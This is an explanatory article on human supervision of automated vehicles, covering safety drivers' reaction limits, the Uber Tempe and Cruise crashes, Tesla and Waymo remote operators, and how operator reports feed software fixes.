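A driver approaching a tyre in the road can't easily tell whether the car will brake for it, because a car that has not started to brake yet behaves just like one that never will. If the driver waits to find out and the car does not react, it is too late to prevent a crash. Braking early prevents the crash, but the driver then never learns whether the car would have reacted. Engineers can sometimes work this out afterwards by replaying the recording in simulation.

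### How long a driver can wait

The time available depends on how gently the car normally brakes. Suppose that it brakes for obstacles at a deceleration *a*. The driver can brake harder, at *b*, but only after a delay *t* for recognising the problem and pressing the pedal. At speed *v*, the car would start to brake *v*²/(2*a*) before the obstacle, and the driver has to decide by *v* · *t* + *v*²/(2*b*). The driver can therefore watch the car for

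*W* = *v*/(2*a*) − *v*/(2*b*) − *t*

seconds before having to act. With a delay of 1 second and a driver who brakes at 7 metres per second squared, this gives:

| Speed | Car brakes at 2 m/s² | Car brakes at 3 m/s² | Car brakes at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mph (10 km/h) | none | none | none |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 1.4 s | 0.3 s | none |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 2.6 s | 0.9 s | none |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 4.2 s | 1.8 s | none |

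"None" means that the driver has to decide whether to intervene before the car would have started to brake. The driver then cannot know whether the intervention was necessary, and neither can anyone who reads the log. A car that brakes gently gives the driver more time, but only if the driver can see the object from far enough away. At 65 mph, a car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared would start braking 211 metres before the tyre, well beyond the reach of low beams.

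Waiting to see whether the car reacts also leads drivers to trust it too much. If the car detects 95 per cent of tyres, a driver who always waits has a 36 per cent chance of seeing it react correctly to all of the first 20, and would then see no reason to act sooner at the next one.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

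| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle, from radar | no path |
| 5.2 | unknown object, from lidar | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
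| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; car suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; alert sounds, car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | driver turns the steering wheel |

Radar and lidar both detected Herzberg more than 5 seconds before the impact, so this was not purely a sensor miss. The software tracked her until the end but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which left it with no record of her movement from which to predict her path. It assumed that unknown objects stood still and that vehicles and bicycles in the next lane would continue along it. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from a steady track of someone it had already classified as a pedestrian.

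Uber's software defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When it finally recognised one, the car held off braking for 1 second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The driver got no alert during that second. Afterwards the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. It could not, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact.

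The lost second made less difference than the four seconds of changing classifications. When that second began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Had it started to brake at once, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39 mph, because Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the limit that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 metres per second cubed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time.

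Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

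### What the driver could see

To the person at the wheel, the crash looked like a silent miss, because the car gave no useful warning. The tablet in the centre of the dashboard displayed the route and the car's movement and let the driver record unusual events, but in the last minutes it showed nothing that called for a response.

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

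An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. The NTSB estimates that such a driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. Allowing for what a driver might have noticed earlier, the investigators estimate that 2 to 4 seconds were available to respond.

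In footage from the car's cameras, Herzberg appears only about 2 seconds before the impact. Police repeated the scene four nights later with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and the officer driving could see this stand-in from 194 metres. The driver was going 5 mph and knew where to look, so that distance overstates how far away a driver would normally have seen her. But the investigators found that visibility at the site was much better than in the video. A test company that judges its drivers' reactions from dashcam footage should therefore check the sight distance at the site.

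Even an attentive driver would have had to decide when to intervene. Uber expected its drivers to take over only when a collision was imminent, not because the system had made an error or misclassified something. When the car left the curve, Herzberg had only just entered the lane next to the car's. A driver following Uber's instruction might have spent much of the 1.9 seconds deciding whether the danger was real.

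The car had also slowed from 44.8 to 43.8 mph by 1.5 seconds before the impact, because it planned to turn right at the next junction. Hardly anyone would notice such a small change, but a driver could easily mistake sharper slowing for a turn as a reaction to the person in the road.

### One driver instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. The driver watched the road, and the person beside them used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safeguard and gave the driver more to do, because recording an event meant looking away from the road. Cruise, by contrast, used two people, Fortune (2019) reported.

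Uber could have detected the phone use. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 drivers through these checks who had broken the rule against phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Finding that many violations in so few checks should have prompted Uber to check more often. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in Tempe. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

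She had also completed at least three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises that used motorised dummies as pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. She had therefore been trained for the situation in which she failed. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency means that people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails.

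### How well people monitor a car

According to a summary of research in *Underload on the Road*, people get worse at detecting rare events during a monotonous task, mostly in the first 15 minutes, and their performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90. The Uber car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg. This research began with radar operators in the 1940s. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025) describes a study that used monotony to tire participants, who sat with nothing to do while an automated car drove seven three-minute laps of a dull closed circuit.

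Automation seems to make the decline steeper. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier 40-minute experiment in which people pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard. On average, drivers of Level 2 cars did about as well as manual drivers, but they got worse faster and reported more hazards that were not there.

Lee and colleagues had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 mph, by day and after dark, both manually and with a hands-off Level 2 system. They told the participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. Even so, most people driving manually reacted before a potential hazard became a real one, while those supervising the system tended to react only afterwards. Drivers also detected hazards later in the dark. The participants were rested and drove during office hours,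 so the results probably show supervision at its best.

Simulator studies often find reassuringly short reaction times to silent failures. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies in which drivers responded within about 1 to 2 seconds when the car plainly needed steering. In the paper's own simulator experiment, automated steering went wrong on a bend without any alert, and people took longer to respond to milder errors. The researchers' model, which accounts for the spread of reaction times, predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible failures, even where the average driver would cope.

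Drivers would probably take longer than these times to catch a missed tyre. Mole and colleagues introduced an error in every 15-second trial, so participants were always expecting one. A steering failure is also easier to notice, because the car drifts towards the edge of the road. A car that misses a tyre keeps driving smoothly down the middle of its lane, and the only sign of the failure is that it does not slow.

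The Swedish test-track drivers faced this situation. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time each step of the response of the 76 drivers whose car did not brake. The object, a garbage bag or a balloon car, had come into view once, 11 seconds ahead, before the vehicle in front hid it.

| Drivers | Typical time of steering before reaching the object | Crashed |
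|---|---|---|
| Low trust in the car (26) | 1.9 s | 0 |
| High trust in the car (46) | 1.1 s | 21 |

The remaining four drivers rated their trust as middling, and none of them crashed. The two main groups first showed visible surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before the object, but acted at different times. Only about half of those who crashed had started to steer by impact, and none had braked. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced some answers. Still, most of them said they had expected the car to act, which fits the delay.

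Drivers first reacted to the garbage bag, a low object, about 2 seconds later than to the balloon car, and 25 of 30 steered to avoid the bag, compared with 29 of 30 for the balloon car. A black tyre at night would probably be harder to notice than either.

Uber required its drivers to hover with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. This shortens the movement needed to take over, but Pipkorn and colleagues found that even holding the wheel did not make drivers steer earlier. However, Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster to silent failures. Both results can be right, because someone holding the wheel may feel a steering error at once but cannot feel that the car has missed an object.

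Practice in taking over seems to help. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people, some requested by the system and some chosen by the driver. People who had experience of taking over and were familiar with automated cars were less likely to respond dangerously late. Experience also made takeovers less demanding when drivers chose them, but not when the system requested them.

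All these experiments, including those from 2025 and 2026, tested ordinary drivers or car-company employees in short sessions. They provide little evidence about professional test drivers, who supervise for whole shifts and have training that the participants lacked. The main evidence on test drivers still comes from crash investigations, which cover only cases where supervision failed.

### Tesla's safety monitors in Austin

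Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, has a larger record of supervised driving. Until May 2026, Tesla asked US regulators to keep its crash descriptions secret. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces all 17 descriptions that the company then released. A safety monitor was in the car during all 17 crashes.

| What happened | Crashes | Speed of the Tesla |
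|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | 0–6 mph |
| The Tesla hit a fixed or parked object | 5 | 1–18 mph |
| A teleoperator drove the Tesla into a fence or barricade | 2 | 8–9 mph |
| A tyre burst on uneven road and the car then hit a kerb | 1 | 17 mph |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 | 27 mph |

In the five collisions with fixed or parked objects, the cars hit a chain, a kerb, a wooden pole, a tow truck and a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street. These collisions look like silent misses, but the descriptions are too short to show whether the software detected the objects. A car that clips a tow truck with its mirror may have detected the truck and misjudged the gap.

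In September 2025, the car turned left across traffic into a parking lot entrance and hit the metal chain at 6 mph, with a monitor and one passenger aboard. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* describes a nearly identical collision in Dallas, at 5 mph. ArenaEV concludes that Tesla's cameras cannot reliably detect thin, suspended barriers. Two collisions make that plausible but do not prove it, because the cameras may have detected the chain and the software may have discarded it.

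The monitor's job was hard even at low speed. At 6 mph, a car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared would start to brake 1.8 metres before the chain. A monitor with a brake pedal and a 1-second delay needs 3.2 metres to stop, so one who waits to see whether the car will brake is too late to keep it from hitting the chain. The car had also slowed for the turn, as it would at any entrance, so the monitor could not tell from its speed whether it had detected the chain. The same arithmetic applies to reversing towards a pole or a kerb. A monitor in the passenger seat without pedals may need even more distance.

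None of the 17 descriptions mentions a monitor braking or steering to avoid the collision. Monitors may still have prevented other collisions, which would not appear in crash reports. If they had prevented nine in ten collisions with fixed objects, the five reported would mean that the software was heading for 50, but if they had prevented half, it would have been heading for only ten. Without a count of interventions, outsiders cannot judge the software separately from the monitors.

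For the same reason, crash rates from this fleet are hard to interpret. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, and concludes that the fleet crashes nearly four times as often as a normal driver. The count overstates the software's share because it includes stationary Teslas that other people hit, but it also leaves out every collision that the monitors prevented, which lowers the rate. By July 2026, Tesla's total had risen to 22 crash reports, according to Electrek (2026).

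### Two-person crews

After the Tempe crash, Uber returned to two people per car when it resumed testing in December 2018. The driver only watched the road and took over when necessary, while the person in the passenger seat recorded events and watched the road as a backup. The NTSB welcomed the change and said the second person also reminded the driver of what the job is. This reminder may be the larger benefit, since a driver is less likely to stream a television show for 40 minutes with a colleague in the car.

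Like two sensors, two people in a test car will often miss the same thing, because they share the same darkness and the same long experience of a car that rarely errs. The passenger also has to speak before the driver can react. In Tempe, a passenger who noticed Herzberg half a second after the curve and needed another half second to call out would have left the driver 0.9 seconds to apply full braking. Controlled experiments that compare one-person and two-person test crews are lacking, so the case for two-person crews rests on this reasoning and on the Uber investigation.

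### Shift limits

Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving a day, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. Afterwards it limited time in the driving seat to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions a fatigue management programme for Waymo's trained operators.

Such limits help protect against tiredness, but they do little about the loss of attention in the first 15 minutes. In Tempe, the driver had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. Two-person crews could swap seats every half hour at a safe stopping place, which would at least break up the monotony. A company that tries this should measure whether it helps, for example by comparing how quickly drivers notice planted objects on a closed course before and after a swap.

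### Driver-facing cameras

Uber's new cars also carried a camera that sounded a chime when the driver had looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. In the Tempe crash, a chime alone might have come too late. If it had sounded 3 seconds after the driver looked down, she would have had 1 second left to begin full braking. The reports would probably have mattered more, because a supervisor who received them could have stopped the car. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, including seven times for at least 3 seconds.

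A camera that checks only whether the eyes are on the road will miss the drivers who look at an obstacle and wait. The Swedish drivers received reminders when they looked away too long or too often, and 21 of them still crashed. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 participants in those experiments to look for drivers likely to crash, and found three patterns in the uneventful half hour beforehand: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at the centre of it, and responding slowly to reminders. About 70 per cent of those who crashed had looked at the road too little.

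Supervisors could use these patterns to decide who should get a break or more training. They should not treat the patterns as proof of inattention, because the researchers derived them from a small group on one test track. A programme that adopts the patterns needs to check how many good drivers they would flag.

### Calling out expected hazards

On a two-person crew, the passenger can name likely hazards before the car reaches them, such as a parking entrance that may have a chain across it or an unlit stretch where the car has missed tyres on the road. The driver then holds a foot over the brake, and both look for that object instead of watching the road in general.

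The evidence for this is indirect. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* reports signs in brain activity that traffic messages may help people pay attention in a partly automated car. Pipkorn and colleagues expect drivers to respond earlier to a hidden obstacle if they are prompted earlier, but they did not test this. Call-outs become less effective if the passenger names every parked car, as briefings do when they are too long. Call-outs work best for the few entries on the day's list that apply to the road ahead.

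### A rule to intervene early

With an early-intervention rule, the driver does not have to judge whether the car will react. For example, the rule can require the driver to brake if there is an object in the lane and the car has not begun to slow by a set distance. That distance has to cover the driver's delay and braking, with a margin. With the figures used above, a driver at 45 mph needs 49 metres, so a rule might require braking at 60. At parking speed the driver has no time to wait for the car to react, so the rule has to be stricter. The car should not enter an entrance that may have a chain across it until the driver has seen that it is clear.

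The Swedish results support such a rule, since the drivers who did not trust the car steered 0.8 seconds earlier and none of them crashed. But the results do not show that an instruction can make people who do trust the car behave the same way. Operators therefore need to practise the rule on a closed course with a car that sometimes brakes by itself and sometimes does not.

A driver who intervenes early will sometimes brake for an object the car would have handled, and a driver behind may not expect it. Managers may also count each takeover as a failure of the car or of the driver, which gives the crew a reason to wait. Uber's tablet offered two labels after a takeover, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a nonhazardous one, usually after odd behaviour by the car. A driver who had braked early for a tyre could not tell whether the car had erred. A third label,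 "took over before the car had to react", would let the driver record what happened without guessing.

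## What remote operators can and cannot see

Unlike a test driver, who sees the road directly, a remote worker sees only the pictures and labels that the car sends, so the worker tends to share the car's blind spots. The worker also has to be connected at the right moment, but a car that has not detected a tyre in its lane does not request help.

### What starts a request

Seven US companies described their remote help in letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck sends a request in situations such as an unusual road closure, and pulls over if nobody answers. Waymo's cars may ask even when they could confidently go on alone. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. They take requests as they come in rather than watching particular cars. The car usually settles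 the question itself before an agent answers. Tesla wrote that its remote staff also work from a queue and cannot connect to a car at will.

A request therefore starts when a car's software registers uncertainty or, at Tesla, when a rider asks for help. Agents could not make up for missing requests by watching constantly, because with one agent for every 43 cars, each car would get only 1.4 seconds of attention per minute.

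Motional, another robotaxi company, is one of the few to publish the reasons for its remote sessions. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of sessions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. Both figures cover only obstacles that the cars had detected.

### What the helper sees and can answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the agent's screen. It shows live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, and the agent can rewind the recordings. The drawing and the video fail in different ways:

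| Why the car missed an object | Drawing | Video |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor points there, as under the car | missing | missing |
| Snow or glare blinds the camera | present only if another sensor detects it | hidden |
| Software deleted the lidar points as road surface | missing | visible in good light |
| Software did not recognise the object in the camera image | missing | visible if the picture is sharp enough |

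A human can thus correct the software's mistakes but cannot fill gaps in the sensors, and an agent who relies on the drawing can do neither. The video also has to keep enough detail. In the earlier example, a box 15 centimetres high was five pixels tall in a narrow-angle camera's image at 100 metres. If the car shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height before sending it, the box is about one pixel tall.

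The delay differs between companies. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the seven companies' answers, gives these one-way figures:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms to US centres; 250 ms to the Philippines |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to helper; 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
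| Aurora and Tesla | no figure |

These delays matter little when a stationary car is waiting for advice, because the agent takes longer than that to think. Waymo says the average exchange takes seconds. Delays matter much more when someone is driving the car remotely, and the senator's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make this dangerous.

Most companies allow remote operators only to advise the car. A Waymo agent can confirm which lane a row of cones closes, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path that the car can reject. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour but cannot control the steering or brakes.

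Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it directly at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo's one comparable tool lets an agent prompt a car stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road to move forward at 2 mph at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

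### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in a lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

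The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds. When she entered its lane about 6.5 metres ahead, the car took about half a second to send its braking command. Braking immediately would have avoided hitting her.

| Time after impact | What the car did | What the remote workers had |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and registered a side impact | no connection yet |
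| 0.2 s | ran over her with its left front wheel | |
| 1.78 s | stopped | |
| 1.83 s | set off to pull over, dragging her | |
| 3.8 s | left front wheel spun, because her body held the car back | |
| within 5 s | still pulling over | live video and sound, slightly delayed |
| 5.8 s | wheel slip put the car in a degraded mode, in which it slowed down | |
| 8.8 s | stopped for good after 20 feet (6 metres) | |
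| 3 min | sent a longer clip | 14 seconds of video, without the dragging |

Within seconds of the impact, the car also sent the workers in Arizona a three-second clip of the collision. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the law firm's report, this clip had low resolution but included sound, while the 14-second clip was sharper but silent.

The car set off because of a combination of errors. Carrier Management (2024) lists three from Exponent's analysis: the car did not detect where the woman was, and it got both the point of impact and its own position wrong. The car's body hid much of her from the lidar. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

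According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision the car pulled over or stayed put depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. It could choose wrongly after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. One former employee, quoted in Mathews's *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (2024), said more generally that Cruise's cars could not see objects too close to the ground.

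The remote workers had almost no chance to stop the car from dragging the woman. They connected up to 5 seconds after the impact, and the car began to slow at 5.8 seconds. A worker who connected at 5 seconds and took 1 second to grasp the situation would have acted no sooner than the car did. If the wheel had not slipped, the car would have dragged her farther, possibly up to 100 feet (30 metres).

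It is still partly unclear what the workers saw. According to a Cruise interviewer's notes, one recalled the woman on the bonnet and said, "You could see and hear the bumps," while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these accounts only after Cruise had laid off both workers. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

Cruise's incident team knew even less. Twenty minutes after the crash, it rated the event a minor collision, based on the remote workers' description. An engineer first reported the car's second movement to colleagues at 3:45 the next morning, after studying data from the remote session. By then, a company contractor had photographed a trail of blood at the scene. Koopman notes that the remote workers should have called emergency services at once, but a bystander called instead.

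Cruise recalled the software a month later and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company reported that the car would have stayed where it was with the new software.

In a Waymo crash in Santa Monica, by contrast, a person was involved before the car moved again. The car hit a student slowly enough that they could walk to the kerb afterwards, and it stopped in its lane almost immediately. NTSB investigators report that a remote agent called 911 and only later gave the car directions to the kerb.

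### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote operator can receive a car's request in time and still answer it wrongly. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The morning was clear, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

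According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined why the agent answered wrongly. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, which may have made its signals seem inactive. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software after other Waymo cars passed stopped school buses.

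A "no" to the question could mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. The agent may have answered about the signals, or about a different part of the picture from the one that prompted the question.

The car also seems to have given the answer too much weight. Suppose that its software put the probability of an active school bus at 90 per cent, and that agents give a wrong "No" in 2 per cent of such cases and a correct one in 98 per cent of the others. After a "No", the odds are

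0.90/0.10 × 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.18

or a probability of about 16 per cent. Under the rule given earlier for braking, the car should still wait unless a needless wait is nearly a fifth as bad as driving past children who are boarding a bus. The real probabilities are not public, but a car that had already stopped for the bus should need strong evidence before it drives on.

### Tesla's remote drivers

When a teleoperator takes over, they control the car directly, so a mistake can cause a crash. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin stopped on the right side of a street and would not continue, so the safety monitor on board requested support. The teleoperator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Tesla's report lists a minor injury.

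The second Austin crash happened in January 2026, after a monitor had asked for help with navigation. According to the crash narrative in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a teleoperator took over while the car was stopped and drove it straight into a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph. The barricade scraped the front left wing and tyre.

Both speeds were within Tesla's limit of 10 mph, but that limit leaves little margin for video delay. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 1 second to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 8 mph travels 5 metres before it starts to brake and 6.3 metres before it stops. At 2 mph, it stops within 1.3 metres. Tesla has not published its delays, and its reports do not explain why the operators failed to stop.

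Driving slowly does not help a remote operator avoid an obstacle that the video doesn't show. In May 2026, a Tesla in Houston needed help to leave a dead-end street. The remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and, at 2 mph, into what Tesla called a hidden tree stump. A person on the spot might have found a stump in long grass by walking ahead of the car.

According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the monitors in the two Austin crashes were sitting behind the wheel. If so, both cars had someone with a direct view and a brake pedal. The monitors may have assumed that the person they had asked for help had seen the obstacle.

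Electrek stresses that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because the reports cover only crashes. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of remote drives that went well, which Tesla does not publish. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted five teleoperator interventions in the reports as of late November 2026.

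### Supervising a car by phone

Tesla owners can also act as remote operators. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, a Level 2 system, brings an empty car across a car park to its owner, who watches on a phone and stops the car by releasing a button.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) opened an investigation of about 2.6 million cars. It describes crashes into posts and parked vehicles in which users had too little time to react. The agency also planned to examine delays in the app's connection. By the time it closed the case in April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. Nobody was injured, and almost all the damage was minor.

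According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, typically early in a session. The app did not give these users a complete view around the car, so they could not tell whether it was about to hit something, for example while reversing close to a kerb. Even with a complete view, a user can brake too late. If a car reverses at 5 km/h, the connection delay is 0.3 seconds and the user takes 1 second to react, the car moves 1.8 metres before it begins to brake, so it would hit a bollard 1.5 metres behind it.

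In two crashes, the user did have the necessary information. In each, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras, and the car did not detect the blockage and hit a parked vehicle. The blockage was visible in the app's video, but neither user stopped the car. They may have mistaken the blurred picture for a bad connection or assumed that the car had other cameras to rely on. In another incident, the user did not stop a car that drove into a gate arm across a garage exit.

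Tesla sent out six software updates during the investigation, four to improve the detection of blocked cameras and two to improve the car's response to gates and other objects. The agency closed the case because incidents were mild and rare, occurring in a fraction of 1 per cent of millions of sessions, but said that this was not a finding that no defect exists. The low severity depends partly on the setting, since a car that fails to detect a bollard at walking pace in a car park does far less harm than one that fails to detect a person.

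### The companies' case for remote help

Remote help keeps stranded cars out of other road users' way. Motional's agents, for instance, can suggest two lane changes to get a car round a blocked pick-up area. Tesla argues that operators with direct control can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field team or the emergency services.

All seven companies say that bad advice cannot make their cars unsafe, because the automated system makes the final decision. Waymo offers a video of a car waiting for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested route. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, including its training, against the industry's guidance. Motional reports no crash or near miss to which remote help contributed.

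These safeguards work against hazards that the car detects. The software had detected the cyclist, so it could reject the route. If an agent suggests a path across a chain that the car has not detected, the software has no basis for rejecting it. The school bus case is more difficult for the companies, because the car had stopped correctly and then followed wrong advice. The senator's office cites that case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances.

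Waymo also reports that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. The cars could call on remote help throughout, so the figure describes the cars and their helpers together. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that safety should be judged for this combination. But the figure does not measure how much the helpers contribute or how often they err, and all seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff intervene. There is no federal standard for remote assistance, and Markey has announced legislation on delay, staff qualifications and reporting.

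### Better views and better questions

After a car touches something it cannot identify, it should stay put until a human has checked all around it. In the Cruise crash, a ten-second wait would have given the remote workers at least five seconds with the live video, and the side camera was showing the woman's legs. Waiting would briefly block a lane. If no camera covers the space under the car, the worker should use the car's speaker to ask someone who can look. In San Francisco, emergency crews used the car's connection to tell the remote staff to keep the car still, eight minutes after the impact.

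A car should also stop by itself when it loses the view its remote operator needs. The two Summon users saw snow on the screen and kept going, so a visible blockage is not enough of a warning. The app could block all movement until the camera is clear, and block reversing if it cannot show the area behind the car. This relies on degradation detection, which missed the snow in both crashes, so a tester should cover each camera in turn, partly and fully, and check that the car does not move.

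The car's own emergency braking should stay active during remote driving. The limits Tesla lists in its letter cover speed, acceleration, connection quality and the state of the car, but not obstacles. Emergency braking would not have helped with a stump that the car could not detect either, but it might have stopped the car before it hit a fence or a barricade.

Questions to the operator should not suggest an answer. The car could ask, "What is the vehicle ahead doing, and may I pass it?" rather than whether it is a school bus with active signals. The operator would then have to look at the lights and stop arms before answering. This takes longer than pressing "No", but the delay is acceptable while the car is stationary. Where speed matters, asking separately about the vehicle and its signals would at least make clear which one a "No" refers to. Operators should also be able to answer "I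 can't tell", which should keep the car where it is.

A second agent who looks at the same blurred video as the first is likely to make the same mistake, just as two people in a test car often miss the same thing. The second agent should therefore see another camera's view or an earlier part of the recording.

Companies can measure their agents' errors by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the ordinary queue. Waymo already trains its agents on recorded events and tracks how often they are correct, but it gave no figures in its letter. If agents answered about 300 different school-bus scenes without a mistake, the calculation used for track tests would put their error rate below 1 per cent. In some scenes, the camera should be blocked so that the only correct answer is "I can't tell".

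## Turning an operator's report into a known limit and a fix

Suppose a test driver brakes for a tyre on the road at night and notes "car did not react". The car may have missed the tyre, or it may have been about to brake. To tell which, engineers need a sensor recording that starts before the driver braked. With it, they can work out what the car would have done and why, and whether other cars in the fleet have the same problem.

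### What to save

Few companies can keep all the data their cars' sensors produce. If the sensors produce 2 gigabytes a second, a ten-hour shift fills 72 terabytes, but a minute fills only 120 gigabytes. The car can therefore overwrite its recording continuously and save the last minute when triggered. The choice of triggers determines which missed detections the engineers can study. Takeovers, bumps and requests for remote help are obvious triggers. The operator also needs a button to save the recording, because none of these happens when the car passes a tyre in the next lane without detecting it.

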